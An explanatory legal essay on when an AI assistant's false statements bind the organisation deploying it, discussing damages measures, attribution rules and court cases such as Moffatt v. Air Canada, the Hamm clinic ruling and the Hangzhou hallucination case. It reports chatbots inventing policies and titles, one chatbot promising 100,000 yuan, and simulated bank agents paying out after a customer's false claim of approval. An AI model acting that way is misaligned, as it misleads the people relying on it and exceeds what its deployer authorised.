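# When an AI assistant's statements should legally bind the organisation that deploys it

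## What does it mean for a statement to bind an organisation?

Companies and public bodies now use AI assistants to answer many questions from customers and citizens. The organisation that offers an assistant to the public is its deployer, though another company usually supplies the underlying language model. An assistant sometimes states a refund rule, a price or a legal entitlement that does not exist, and people act on the answer. In law, a representation is a statement of fact, policy or intention that another person may act on. A representation is binding if the deployer must do what it says, or must pay as if it had been true.

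In an invented example, a customer bought walking shoes from a shop for £120 and has been wearing them for forty days. She asks the shop's assistant whether she can still return them, and it says the shop accepts worn shoes within 90 days. The real limit is 30. She spends £12 on a train to the shop, where staff refuse the shoes and charge her £5, the shop's fee for inspecting worn shoes that it rejects. She is left with shoes that would sell for £30 second-hand.

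The law could attach any of six consequences to the assistant's answer. They run here from strongest to weakest.

| Consequence | What the shop must do | Worth to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Perform the statement | Take the shoes, refund £120 and return the £5 fee | £95 (£125 less the £30 shoes) |
| Pay the expectation measure | Leave her the shoes and pay the difference in money | £95 |
| Pay the reliance measure | Repay the train fare and the fee | £17 |
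| Waive a penalty | Return the fee | £5 |
| Stop repeating the error | Correct the assistant for later customers | £0 |
| Nothing | Nothing | £0 |

The expectation measure is compensation that puts a person where she would be if the statement had been true. The customer would still have paid for the train, but she would have £120 instead of the used shoes and would have paid no fee. Performance puts her in the same position, differing only in who has to find a buyer for the shoes. The reliance measure puts her where she would be if the assistant had never made the statement, which is at home with the shoes and £17 better off.

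That £17 depends on when she asked. If she had asked on day 20, and would otherwise have returned the shoes in time, the answer cost her the refund and the reliance measure rises to £95. If she had asked before buying, and bought only because of the answer, undoing the purchase is worth £107 to her. That is more than the expectation measure, because she also gets the train fare back. Fuller and Perdue's *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936), the standard account of these measures, allows for such cases because reliance can include opportunities that a person gave up as well as money that she spent.

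Fuller and Perdue also identified a restitution interest, which covers value that one side gained from the other's reliance. In the shoe case that is only the £5 fee. They thought restitution had the strongest claim to a court's help, since one party has lost exactly what the other has gained, and they ranked reliance second and expectation last. Expectation is the most generous remedy but the hardest to justify, because it "compensates" people by giving them something they never had. Fuller and Perdue argued that disappointment alone cannot explain it, because no legal system enforces every promise whose breach causes resentment. Treating a contract as private law that the parties made for themselves does not help much either, since most contracts have no terms on what should follow a breach. They found an economic explanation, based on how a credit economy works, more promising. Later scholars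 have found the threefold scheme dated as a theory of contract, but anyone who wants the shop to pay £95 rather than £17 still needs a reason beyond the customer's annoyance.

### Attribution, reliance and remedy

Arguments about a chatbot's mistake tend to treat three questions as one: whose statement it was, whether the person could rely on it, and what remedy follows. The distinction matters because a deployer may have to accept a statement as its own and still owe nothing for it.

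Attribution is the legal step that treats an assistant's output as the organisation's own statement. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a template statute on automated contracting, known as a model law, that states can enact. Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome is not in itself a reason to deny attribution. The official guide to the model law lists factors that may identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited from it. All of these point to the shop, even if another company runs the model and nobody at the shop foresaw a 90-day answer. The guide also treats automated systems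 as tools with no will or legal personality of their own, which rules out holding a chatbot responsible for its own statements. The airline in the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) argued roughly for that, without success.

Article 7 leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law. The guide gives liability as an example of what the article does not cover.

English law is less settled, even on attribution. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of existing law drafted by a team of lawyers. According to Enyo Law's summary in *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), no English authority decides whether an AI can make a statement on behalf of a person or company. An organisation may be liable if it holds its chatbot out as communicating on its behalf, or if it represents, openly or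 by implication, that the chatbot's answers are correct. A shop that runs an assistant under its own name on its own returns page comes close to holding it out in this way, whether or not it also represents that the answers are correct.

Reliance is about whether the customer acted on the statement and whether it was reasonable to do so. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's note on the January 2026 draft of the statement, expects claims for negligent misrepresentation to depend on whether someone assumed responsibility for the information and whether it was reasonable in the context to rely on it. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, report that the draft's core conclusions were largely unchanged after consultation. The customer in the example acted on the answer, since she took a train because of it. A 90-day limit for worn shoes is generous but believable,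 unlike one of 90 years. Her case is weaker if her receipt gave the 30-day limit. A different customer who turned up on day 60 without ever using the assistant did not rely on it.

Even if a customer succeeds on both points, what she recovers depends on the type of claim. If the answer became part of a contract, damages normally put her in the position she would have been in had the contract been performed (the expectation measure). Outside contract, she has to prove negligence, and the court will then usually compensate the loss she suffered by acting on the statement (the reliance measure). Enyo Law summarises the English position as being that, without a contractual warranty or fault, the person who suffers the loss generally bears it. The main exception is strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays however careful it was, but for AI this currently covers only physical products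 such as robots. A shop that had tested its assistant thoroughly and given no contractual warranty might therefore owe nothing to a customer who reasonably believed the assistant's statement, even if the statement is legally treated as the shop's own.

### How an assistant produces an answer

Whether a deployer was careless depends partly on what caused the error. A typical customer-service assistant combines a language model with written instructions and a store of documents.

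The instructions come at the start of the text that the model processes. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) includes a sample for a test airline agent. The sample gives the model the role of a professional agent who follows company policy, lists fourteen tools for jobs such as cancelling a reservation or transferring the customer to a human, and sets rules for asking the customer questions.

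When a customer types a question, a search program looks through the deployer's documents and adds the closest matches to the text of the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The chatbot in *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), a project to help Indian consumers with complaints, also takes the earlier conversation into account. The language model then extends the text one fragment at a time. It computes the probability of each possible next fragment, given the text so far, and the program picks one. Nothing in this basic loop checks the finished sentence against the deployer's returns policy. The policy affects the answer because it is in the text, but the rest of the text and the patterns the model learned in training affect it too.

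The assistant could therefore answer "90 days" even if every line of the shop's documents were correct. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, models make unsupported statements when the retrieved passages are on topic but insufficient, when documents conflict, or when the model overlooks material in the middle of a long text. In the shop, the search might return the general returns page, which allows 90 days for unworn goods, and miss the page on footwear. It might return both pages along with last winter's offer of 90 days on everything, which conflicts with the footwear page. Or the footwear exception might be halfway down a long page. The assistant might also retrieve the relevant passage but ignore it, use the wrong information or make something up, which *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) calls misuse of retrieved results.

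These errors can be small and easy to miss. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses a benchmark in which people marked every passage that the source did not support. One answer told the reader to scroll to the "Default browser" section of a page, but the source called that section "Web browser". Turning 30 days into 90 is the same kind of mistake. Of the 2,700 answers in the test set, 943 contained at least one unsupported passage, though older models wrote those answers, so the share is a poor guide to current assistants. Instructions only partly help. *Grahak-Nyay*'s developers told their model to admit when a question fell outside its documents, and they still regard invented answers as a major concern.

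AI assistants fail more often on harder tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated bank with 698 documents on its products and procedures, using requests such as disputing a payment or replacing a card. The average task needed information from about 19 documents. The best model completed 25.5% of tasks when it had to search for the information itself, and the best result was still only 39.7% when models were given the necessary documents. Scores have since risen, and the top listed model now reaches 51.3% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which comes from the same framework. The scoring depends on whether the bank's records end up correct, so a failed task does not necessarily involve a false statement. Still, the results with the documents supplied show that a deployer cannot fix the problem just by keeping its web pages accurate.

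### How an assistant differs from a human clerk

If a shop's clerk misstates the returns policy, the shop can be vicariously liable, meaning that it is legally responsible for its employee's wrong even if it was not at fault itself. Enyo Law explains that under English law the shop cannot be vicariously liable for an AI assistant, because an AI is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong. A customer misled by an assistant therefore has to show that the statement was the shop's own, or that someone at the shop was careless.

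An assistant can repeat a mistake to far more customers than a confused clerk, who might mislead a dozen before a colleague steps in. If the assistant gives the 90-day answer to 2,000 customers, and 300 of them make the same wasted trip, the shop owes £28,500 on the expectation measure and £5,100 on the reliance measure. The mistake may also be hard to catch, because the same question does not always produce the same answer, and a manager who tries the returns question once may well see the right one. In the bank simulation, the model that completed 39.7% of tasks when given the documents completed only 26.8% in all four of four attempts.

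It is easier, however, to prove what an AI assistant said than what an employee said in person. A customer who was told "90 days" across a counter has only her memory, while an assistant's exact words are normally saved in a log. Enyo Law advises lawyers to consider early on whether audit logs and testing records exist and how to preserve them. But the deployer usually holds the log, and the log doesn't explain why the assistant gave a particular answer. The assistant's reasoning is often opaque and may be impossible to recover afterwards.

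Customers can also steer an assistant in ways that would not work on most clerks. Shi and colleagues describe a simulated customer who claims that the bank has approved all his disputes and asks for the money. The bank's system shows that one dispute is still under review, but many models pay out without checking. Misplaced trust of this kind accounted for about 4% of the failures they analysed. This matters for reliance, because a customer who typed "your colleague already agreed to 90 days, please confirm" and received a yes has a much weaker claim that the shop misled them.

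A clerk who is unsure will often hesitate, or go and ask. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that when an assistant invents part of an answer, nothing in the writing marks that part. Unless the assistant is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches its accuracy, the customer loses a cue that people ordinarily use to decide whether to double-check. That makes it harder to blame her for believing the answer.

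### Private organisations and public authorities

The shop's managers are free to honour the 90-day answer as a gesture of goodwill. Private law, which governs dealings between people and companies, starts from that freedom. If a court compels the managers to honour the answer, the shop's owners bear the cost. The taskforce's statement covers only private law, and UNCITRAL's model law covers only contracts.

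A public authority has only the powers that the law gives it, and anything it does beyond them is ultra vires. Suppose a city's assistant tells a resident that she can claim a heating grant within 90 days of moving in, when the statute sets a strict limit of 30. No official could lawfully accept a claim made after day 30, whatever anyone had promised. If a court made the city pay, the assistant's mistake would override the statute at taxpayers' expense, and the resident would do better than neighbours whom the city had correctly turned away on day 31. But she has a grievance that the shoe customer lacks, because she cannot get the grant from another city and had good reason to think that the authority in charge of it would know its rules.

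Public law deals with this tension through its own doctrines. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, for example, a court will protect, within limits, an expectation that arises from an authority's promise or practice. The remedies also differ, because a court reviewing an authority's decision will more often set it aside or order the authority to decide again than award money. The lower rows of the table matter more here too. For example, a tax office that gave a taxpayer the wrong deadline may still have to collect the tax, but it can often drop the penalty for paying late.

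These rules do not cover everything a public body does. When the same city sells museum tickets, ordinary contract law generally applies, so the city might have to honour a ticket price its assistant misquoted while owing the grant applicant nothing.

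## What have courts decided when a chatbot misinformed someone?

Few judgments deal with chatbots that gave someone false information, and most come from lower courts. Judges in Canada and Germany have treated the false statement as the organisation's own, while a Chinese court refused to treat a chatbot's promise of money that way. The misled person received compensation only in the Canadian case.

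| Court and date | False statement | Who sued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, February 2024 | Passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling | The passenger | C$812.02, including interest and fees |
| Hangzhou, December 2025 | False details of a university campus, then a promise of 100,000 yuan for the error | The user | Claim dismissed |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Two doctors held specialist titles | A consumer association | Injunction and €260 in costs |
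| Munich, 28 May 2026 | Two publishers ran subscription scams | The publishers | Interim injunction |

### The airline and the bereavement fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot's answer about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out requests after the trip. Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back. Air Canada then refused a partial refund, although one of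 its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. The claimant has to prove five things, and Rivers found all of them:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Air Canada did, as a service provider dealing with a consumer.
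2. The representation was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
3. The defendant made the representation negligently. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on it. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
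5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare applied.

The finding of negligence has the weakest support. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. It argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, and Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. That reply is a good answer on reliance, but it shows little about how carefully anyone had built or tested the chatbot. An airline with test records might have disputed that it had been careless.

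The chatbot may not have been generative, since the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Carelessness would be easy to infer if an employee had written the 90-day answer into a script, but it is harder to infer when a language model produces a false answer from correct documents.

Air Canada's best-known argument was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It was the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, and not the airline, who described this as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". He called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat.

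The airline also relied on its tariff, the standard conditions that govern its tickets. It described what the tariff said but did not produce the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. Whether a clear term in the tariff would have defeated the claim remains open.

### What the airline had to pay, and why

Rivers stated the reliance measure, which puts Moffatt in the position they would have been in if the airline had never made the misrepresentation. Given the finding that Moffatt would not have flown at the full fare, they would seemingly have stayed in Vancouver and kept the money. Compensation on that basis would be the price of both tickets, less whatever the two flights were worth to Moffatt.

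The tribunal instead compared the price paid with the actual market value at the time of sale, and it took the bereavement fare of C$380 each way as the market value. But that fare was a concession to bereaved passengers, and nothing in the decision suggests that other people could buy a last-minute seat for it. If the tribunal had used the ordinary fare, the difference would have been zero. Moffatt received the discount that the chatbot had promised, which is the expectation measure of damages, although the tribunal did not call it that.

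Different reasoning could have led to the same sum. Air Canada offered the reduced fare to people who followed its procedure before travelling, and Moffatt telephoned the airline on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be. If the chatbot had stated the rule correctly, Moffatt could probably have applied in time and paid C$380 each way. Moffatt would then have lost the discount itself because of the false answer, just as the shoe customer who asked on day 20 lost a refund, and the reliance and expectation measures would give the same amount. Rivers made no such finding. The tribunal also did not discuss that Moffatt first applied on 17 November, a day before the return flight, with half of the travel still ahead.

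The tribunal also miscalculated the award. The fare, fixed charges and tax it listed for each flight give a larger amount than it awarded.

| | Outward flight | Return flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | C$695 + 62.12 + 37.86 = 794.98 | C$681 + 67.12 + 97.26 = 845.38 | C$1,640.36 |
| Due at the bereavement fare | C$380 + 62.12 + 22.11 = 464.23 | C$380 + 67.12 + 58.13 = 505.25 | C$969.48 |
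| Difference | C$330.75 | C$340.13 | C$670.88 |

The tribunal overstated the reduced outward fare by C$10, at C$474.23, and understated the total paid by C$10, at C$1,630.36. It therefore awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$20 less than its own figures support. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the order to C$812.02. Moffatt had asked for C$880, assuming that the C$380 fare already included taxes and charges.

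Air Canada could have influenced the amount awarded, but it produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline. He also refused to deduct a C$200 goodwill coupon because the airline could not show that Moffatt had accepted it. Because *Moffatt* was a small claim that the airline defended poorly, it is a weak basis for a general rule that companies must honour their chatbots' promises.

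### The clinic and the specialist titles

Aesthetify, a German cosmetic treatment company, used a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), its managing directors, who call themselves Dr Rick and Dr Nick, are social media personalities with their own reality show. On 3 April 2025 a user asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot answered yes. In reply to two further questions, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and in aesthetic treatments. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

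A consumer association wrote to the clinic a week later, asking it to sign an undertaking not to repeat the claims and to pay €260 for the warning. The clinic admitted the error, which it called a regrettable technical oversight, but would not sign or pay. The association sued under German unfair competition law, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on every point (case 4 UKl 3/25).

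This case was a stronger test of attribution than *Moffatt* because the clinic's website had never described the two directors as specialists and, according to the clinic, a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the site's texts and frequently asked questions. The site did advertise the specialist qualifications of other current and former doctors, and the chatbot may have confused them with the directors, though nobody established the cause. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided any particular answer. The court still held the clinic responsible. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) summarises the result as responsibility even for a chatbot that runs only on correct data.

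The judges based their decision on the clinic's control over the chatbot. After the warning letter, the clinic had switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from answers. The false claims stopped after these changes, which the court took as proof that the clinic decisively influenced how the chatbot communicated and that the chatbot was a technical means through which the clinic spoke to patients. The judges compared it to software that assembles legal documents from a customer's answers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in 2021 that such documents were the work of the company behind the software, even though no employee took part in producing each one.

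The repair is less conclusive than the judges suggest. It shows that the clinic could suppress one kind of answer once it knew about the problem, but not that it could have prevented every false answer beforehand. A filter on the word *Facharzt* is also crude, because it stops the chatbot from using the title for the clinic's genuine specialists.

The court also argued that the clinic should have foreseen questions about its doctors' qualifications. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether their doctor is a specialist, and the clinic itself used specialist qualifications in its advertising. A careful operator would therefore have made sure before launch that the chatbot answered such questions properly. The judges offered this argument only in case rules on preventing other people's wrongdoing applied. Their main view was that those rules were irrelevant because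 the chatbot was not another person and the clinic had broken the law itself.

The judges also rejected the argument that the public knows chatbots make mistakes and checks their answers. They said that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer errors, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. The questions in this case were neutral, and the judges left open what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

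The clinic only had to stop making the false statements and pay the €260 with interest. A culpable breach of the injunction could cost it up to €250,000 or lead to the detention of its directors. It did not have to make the doctors specialists or compensate patients as if they had been. The court said the clinic could choose how to comply, for example by changing its advertising or by having the doctors complete the training, but patients had no right to insist on the training. In the shoe example, this corresponds to the second weakest of the six consequences, an order to stop repeating the error.

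A patient who booked a treatment because of the titles might have a claim for money, but would have to prove it in a separate case. The court gave leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question of attribution was new. In June 2026, CMS recorded the judgment as not final.

### The promise of 100,000 yuan

The user who sued in Hangzhou, a man surnamed Liang, argued that the chatbot had promised to pay him, an argument that neither Moffatt nor the German consumer association made. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报. In June 2025 Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the university's campuses. When he corrected it, it repeated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) in compensation if it was wrong. After he pasted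 in information from the university's website, it acknowledged the error and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did so, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that had developed the chatbot and ran it.

The court first asked whether the promise was a declaration of intention, the legal act by which a person takes on an obligation. It gave four reasons why it was not:

- An AI has no civil legal status, so it cannot make such a declaration itself or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.
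- The company had not used the chatbot as a tool to set out or convey its own intention to pay.
- Neither common understanding nor business practice gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had told anyone it would be bound by what the chatbot generated.

Only the first reason would apply to every chatbot. The others depend on what the company did and what a user could reasonably believe, so a court could reach a different result when a business sets up an assistant to tell customers its terms.

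Liang also claimed compensation for the false information itself. He said that because of it he had missed a chance to apply to the university and had to spend money checking the facts and pursuing the claim. The judges applied the ordinary fault rule in China's Civil Code rather than strict product liability, because the chatbot was a service with no specific fixed use and no workable quality standard for inspecting it. They added that its output was not usually highly dangerous, that providers had limited ability to foresee or control that output, and that liability without fault could hold back the industry.

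The court set out three duties for deciding whether the company was at fault. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits, warn users clearly that answers may be inaccurate, and take the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained in a comment alongside 浙江法治报's report that the first is a duty of result, so producing prohibited content is enough to establish fault. For accuracy, a provider need only make a reasonable effort. The company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, so the court concluded that it had taken reasonable care.

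The claim would have failed even if the company had been careless. Liang produced no evidence that he had missed an application or lost money, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decisions. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the judgment to December 2025. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

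### Is the difference in the law or in the chatbot?

Moffatt won in Canada and Liang lost in China, but Liang would very probably have lost in British Columbia too. A claim for negligent misrepresentation there requires both reasonable reliance and loss. Liang had already caught the chatbot in an error when it promised him the money, which makes it hard to argue that he reasonably relied on the promise, and he proved no loss. The different outcomes therefore do not show that Canadian and Chinese law would treat the same facts differently.

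It is harder to judge how Moffatt would have fared in the Hangzhou court. Unlike the company that Liang sued, an airline that uses a chatbot to explain its fares is conveying its own terms, and it decides what the right answers are. CTILS reports that the Hangzhou judges thought it technically unrealistic for a general-purpose provider to check answers across every field of knowledge, but an airline's chatbot covers only a few dozen policies, which the airline wrote. Moffatt had also bought two tickets because of the answer.

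The fault rule could still make a difference. If Air Canada had displayed prominent warnings and used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy, a court that followed the Hangzhou reasoning might find that it had taken reasonable care and dismiss the claim. Rivers, who saw no reason why a customer should have to double-check the airline's website, might well have found against the airline anyway. The kind of chatbot and the absence of loss explain Liang's defeat. The two approaches would lead to different results only in a case against a careful deployer, which no court in these cases has had to decide.

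The legal questions also differed. Liang mainly argued that the company had made him a promise, so the judges had to decide whether it had intended to be bound. Moffatt complained of a false statement about an existing policy, and a company can make such a statement negligently without intending to promise anything. In Hamm the issue was whether an answer counted as the clinic's commercial conduct. The Hangzhou ruling therefore doesn't establish a general rule that a chatbot's answers are never its operator's statements.

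All three tribunals agreed that a chatbot has no legal standing of its own. The tribunals in British Columbia and Hamm concluded that only the organisation could answer for the chatbot's statement, while the one in Hangzhou treated the lack of standing as one reason why no promise existed.

The Hamm judges also thought that many consumers place special trust in a computer's answer. A senior judge of the Hangzhou court, by contrast, commented on the case in 浙江法治报 that the public should treat generative AI as an aid to writing and searching, not as a reliable authority, and should check what it produces. The two positions are partly compatible, since the first describes what consumers do and the second what they ought to do. A person who asks a clinic's chatbot about the clinic's doctors also has better grounds for trust than someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a university unconnected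 with it. But the Hamm judges cited no survey to support their view of consumers, and a court with evidence on the point might reach a different conclusion about reliance.

Neither *Moffatt* nor Hamm requires a deployer that took proper care to pay compensation. In *Moffatt*, Rivers applied a negligence rule, even if he found negligence on little evidence. In Hamm, the German court could order the clinic to stop without finding it at fault. DLA Piper suggests that the two decisions may point to a trend in which courts effectively hold companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. That fairly describes how little the defendants' care mattered in practice, but it overstates the law.

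### When the false statement is about someone else

LG München I (2026), a ruling against Google by Munich's regional court, extends attribution to a statement about people who were not using the system. It concerned AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for a publishing house together with the German word for a scam. The resulting summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The summary had confused the publisher and a company the publisher owns with unrelated businesses. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that mentioned neither the publisher nor that company.

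Under German law, the operator of an ordinary search engine becomes liable for the pages it links to only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation, because it did not write those pages and the internet would be unusable without search. The court refused to extend this protection to Google's summaries. Google's system had put the material into its own words and structure and had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have compared the summary with its sources. Users could also manage without the summaries, since the ordinary links already made the information searchable.

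Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The court answered that whoever makes a statement is normally still liable for it even if others could have disproved it, and that the summary read as a complete answer with no hint that it might be unreliable. It added that Google's argument would undermine the product, because a summary that users had to check against every link would save them little work.

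The judges also noted that the publishers would have no remedy if nobody was liable for the summary. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. Similarly, when a shop's assistant invents a returns policy that is nowhere in the shop's documents, there is no one other than the shop to hold responsible for it.

The case is much less helpful on whether a statement should bind the organisation that deploys the AI, because the publishers had not relied on the summary. They complained that it had damaged their reputation, and an order to stop repeating the claims gave them what they wanted. The court also considered whether Google's duty to check began only after a complaint, but did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained in early February 2026 and Google had still not checked the summary against its sources. Google said it would appeal and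 described the errors as "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims* (2026).

Other German courts have ruled similarly on attribution. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists two rulings from September 2025, one in Frankfurt that accepted such liability in principle under competition law and one in Hamburg that applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. Vetrugno concludes that the principle applies beyond search engines, and that a business is now responsible for whatever its generative system tells people. His conclusion is plausible as a forecast for Germany, though the Hamm judgment was open to appeal and the Munich injunction was only interim.

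Even when an organisation is responsible for what its AI says, a legal claim over the statement may still fail. kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II* reports that a Berlin court rejected claims over AI search results for perfumes that imitate well-known brands. The court found no trade mark infringement, and the unfair competition claim failed because the parties were not competitors.

### Disputes that never reached judgment

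In the United States, DLA Piper was not aware of any decision like *Moffatt* or Hamm when it reviewed the field in June 2026. In the nearest cases, plaintiffs alleged that a chatbot had practised medicine or law without a licence. Others had sued AI companies for defamation or for harm to users' mental health, the latter mostly under product liability law. A refund of a few hundred dollars is rarely worth a lawsuit, which may be one reason courts see so few of these disputes. Moffatt could sue without a lawyer because British Columbia has a cheap tribunal that decides small claims on written evidence.

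Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes how an AI, on behalf of its company, offered a Chinese security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and proposed a date to sign the contract. The deal never happened. Under the Hangzhou court's reasoning, he would have had little chance of enforcing the offer unless the company had done something to suggest that its chatbot could buy poems.

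In other cases the company backs down before a court rules. In April 2025 users of Cursor, an AI programming tool, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed the company's support address, and "Sam", an AI system, replied that a subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed. Users complained online, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, before a co-founder corrected the answer and apologised. The company refunded the customer who had reported it and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

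Cursor's mistake differs from the airline's because it made the company's terms look worse than they were. No customer would want a court to enforce the invented limit of one device, and customers would recover nothing on the expectation measure, since they would have been worse off if the statement had been true. A customer who cancelled and paid more for another tool could have a loss on the reliance measure, but a rule that only made companies honour their chatbots' statements would not help her.

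## When can a chatbot's promise form or change a contract?

A customer who cannot prove that a deployer was careless may still be able to claim expectation damages in contract by proving that it made her a promise. Liang made this argument in Hangzhou and lost, but he had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university. The argument is more likely to succeed against a shop whose assistant quotes prices and takes orders.

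### What a reasonable customer would understand

A contract forms when one side makes an offer definite enough to accept and the other accepts it on the same terms. Common-law systems also require consideration, which means that each side must give or promise something in exchange, though courts do not ask whether the exchange was fair. Judges decide whether someone made an offer by an objective test, asking what a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood from the words and the circumstances. In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), the Singapore Court of Appeal justified this approach by the need for commercial certainty. The test carries over to chatbots fairly easily because it does not depend on what the seller privately intended.

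Much of what an assistant writes is not an offer. A price on a web page usually only invites customers to make offers. The customer's order is then the offer, which the shop may accept or refuse. An assistant goes beyond such an invitation if it tells a customer that she can have a particular coat for £40 and asks whether to place the order, because she only has to say yes. A statement that the shop takes back worn shoes within 90 days is not an offer, but it can become a term of a later purchase. To decide whether it has, English courts ask whether a reasonable person would think the speaker was promising that the statement was true. They are more likely to find such a promise when the speaker is better placed to know the facts, as a shop is with its own returns policy.

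The shoe customer asked after she had paid, so she would have to argue that the answer changed an existing contract. English law generally requires fresh consideration for a change, and she gave nothing for the extra 60 days. Estoppel, which stops someone going back on a statement after another person has relied on it, probably won't get her the refund either, because English courts generally allow estoppel of this kind only as a defence. Estoppel would be more useful if the shop were suing a customer for a late-payment charge that its assistant had waived. The shoe customer would have a better chance under American law, because the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law whose sales rules nearly every US state has enacted, lets the parties change a sale of goods without consideration. American courts also sometimes enforce a promise because someone relied on it.

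### When no human knew of the message

Sellers made contracts through machines before they had websites. In an English case of 1971, Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by paying. In 2007 an English court applied similar reasoning to software that checked insurance brokers' requests against criteria the insurers had agreed and issued policies automatically. The policies bound insurers who did not yet know about them. The Singapore Court of Appeal drew on both decisions in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) when it upheld contracts made by two trading programs.

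In each of these cases a person had set the limits in advance, such as the price of parking or the risks an insurer would cover. A language model has no such limits unless the deployer builds them in. The cases show that a deployer cannot escape a contract merely because nobody read the message, but not that the deployer agreed to everything the model might write.

American legislation is similar. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which every state except New York has enacted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without human review. Under section 14, enacted by the Minnesota Legislature, for example, as *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one, including when the person freely does something that she knows, or has reason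 to know, will make the program complete the deal. Ordinary law determines the terms of the contract, under a rule that appears in full in another version of the section, *Automated transaction*.

The Act's official commentary says the necessary human intention comes from programming and using the machine. It also anticipated programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition if such programs were developed. Section 10 lets an individual undo her own error if the program gave her no chance to correct it. A business whose program makes an error has no matching right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

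Under a comparable rule in Article 5 of the UNCITRAL model law, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no natural person reviewed what the system did. UNCITRAL's drafters also considered a rule on how to establish a user's state of mind in such cases. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation, but the drafters left the matter to judges.

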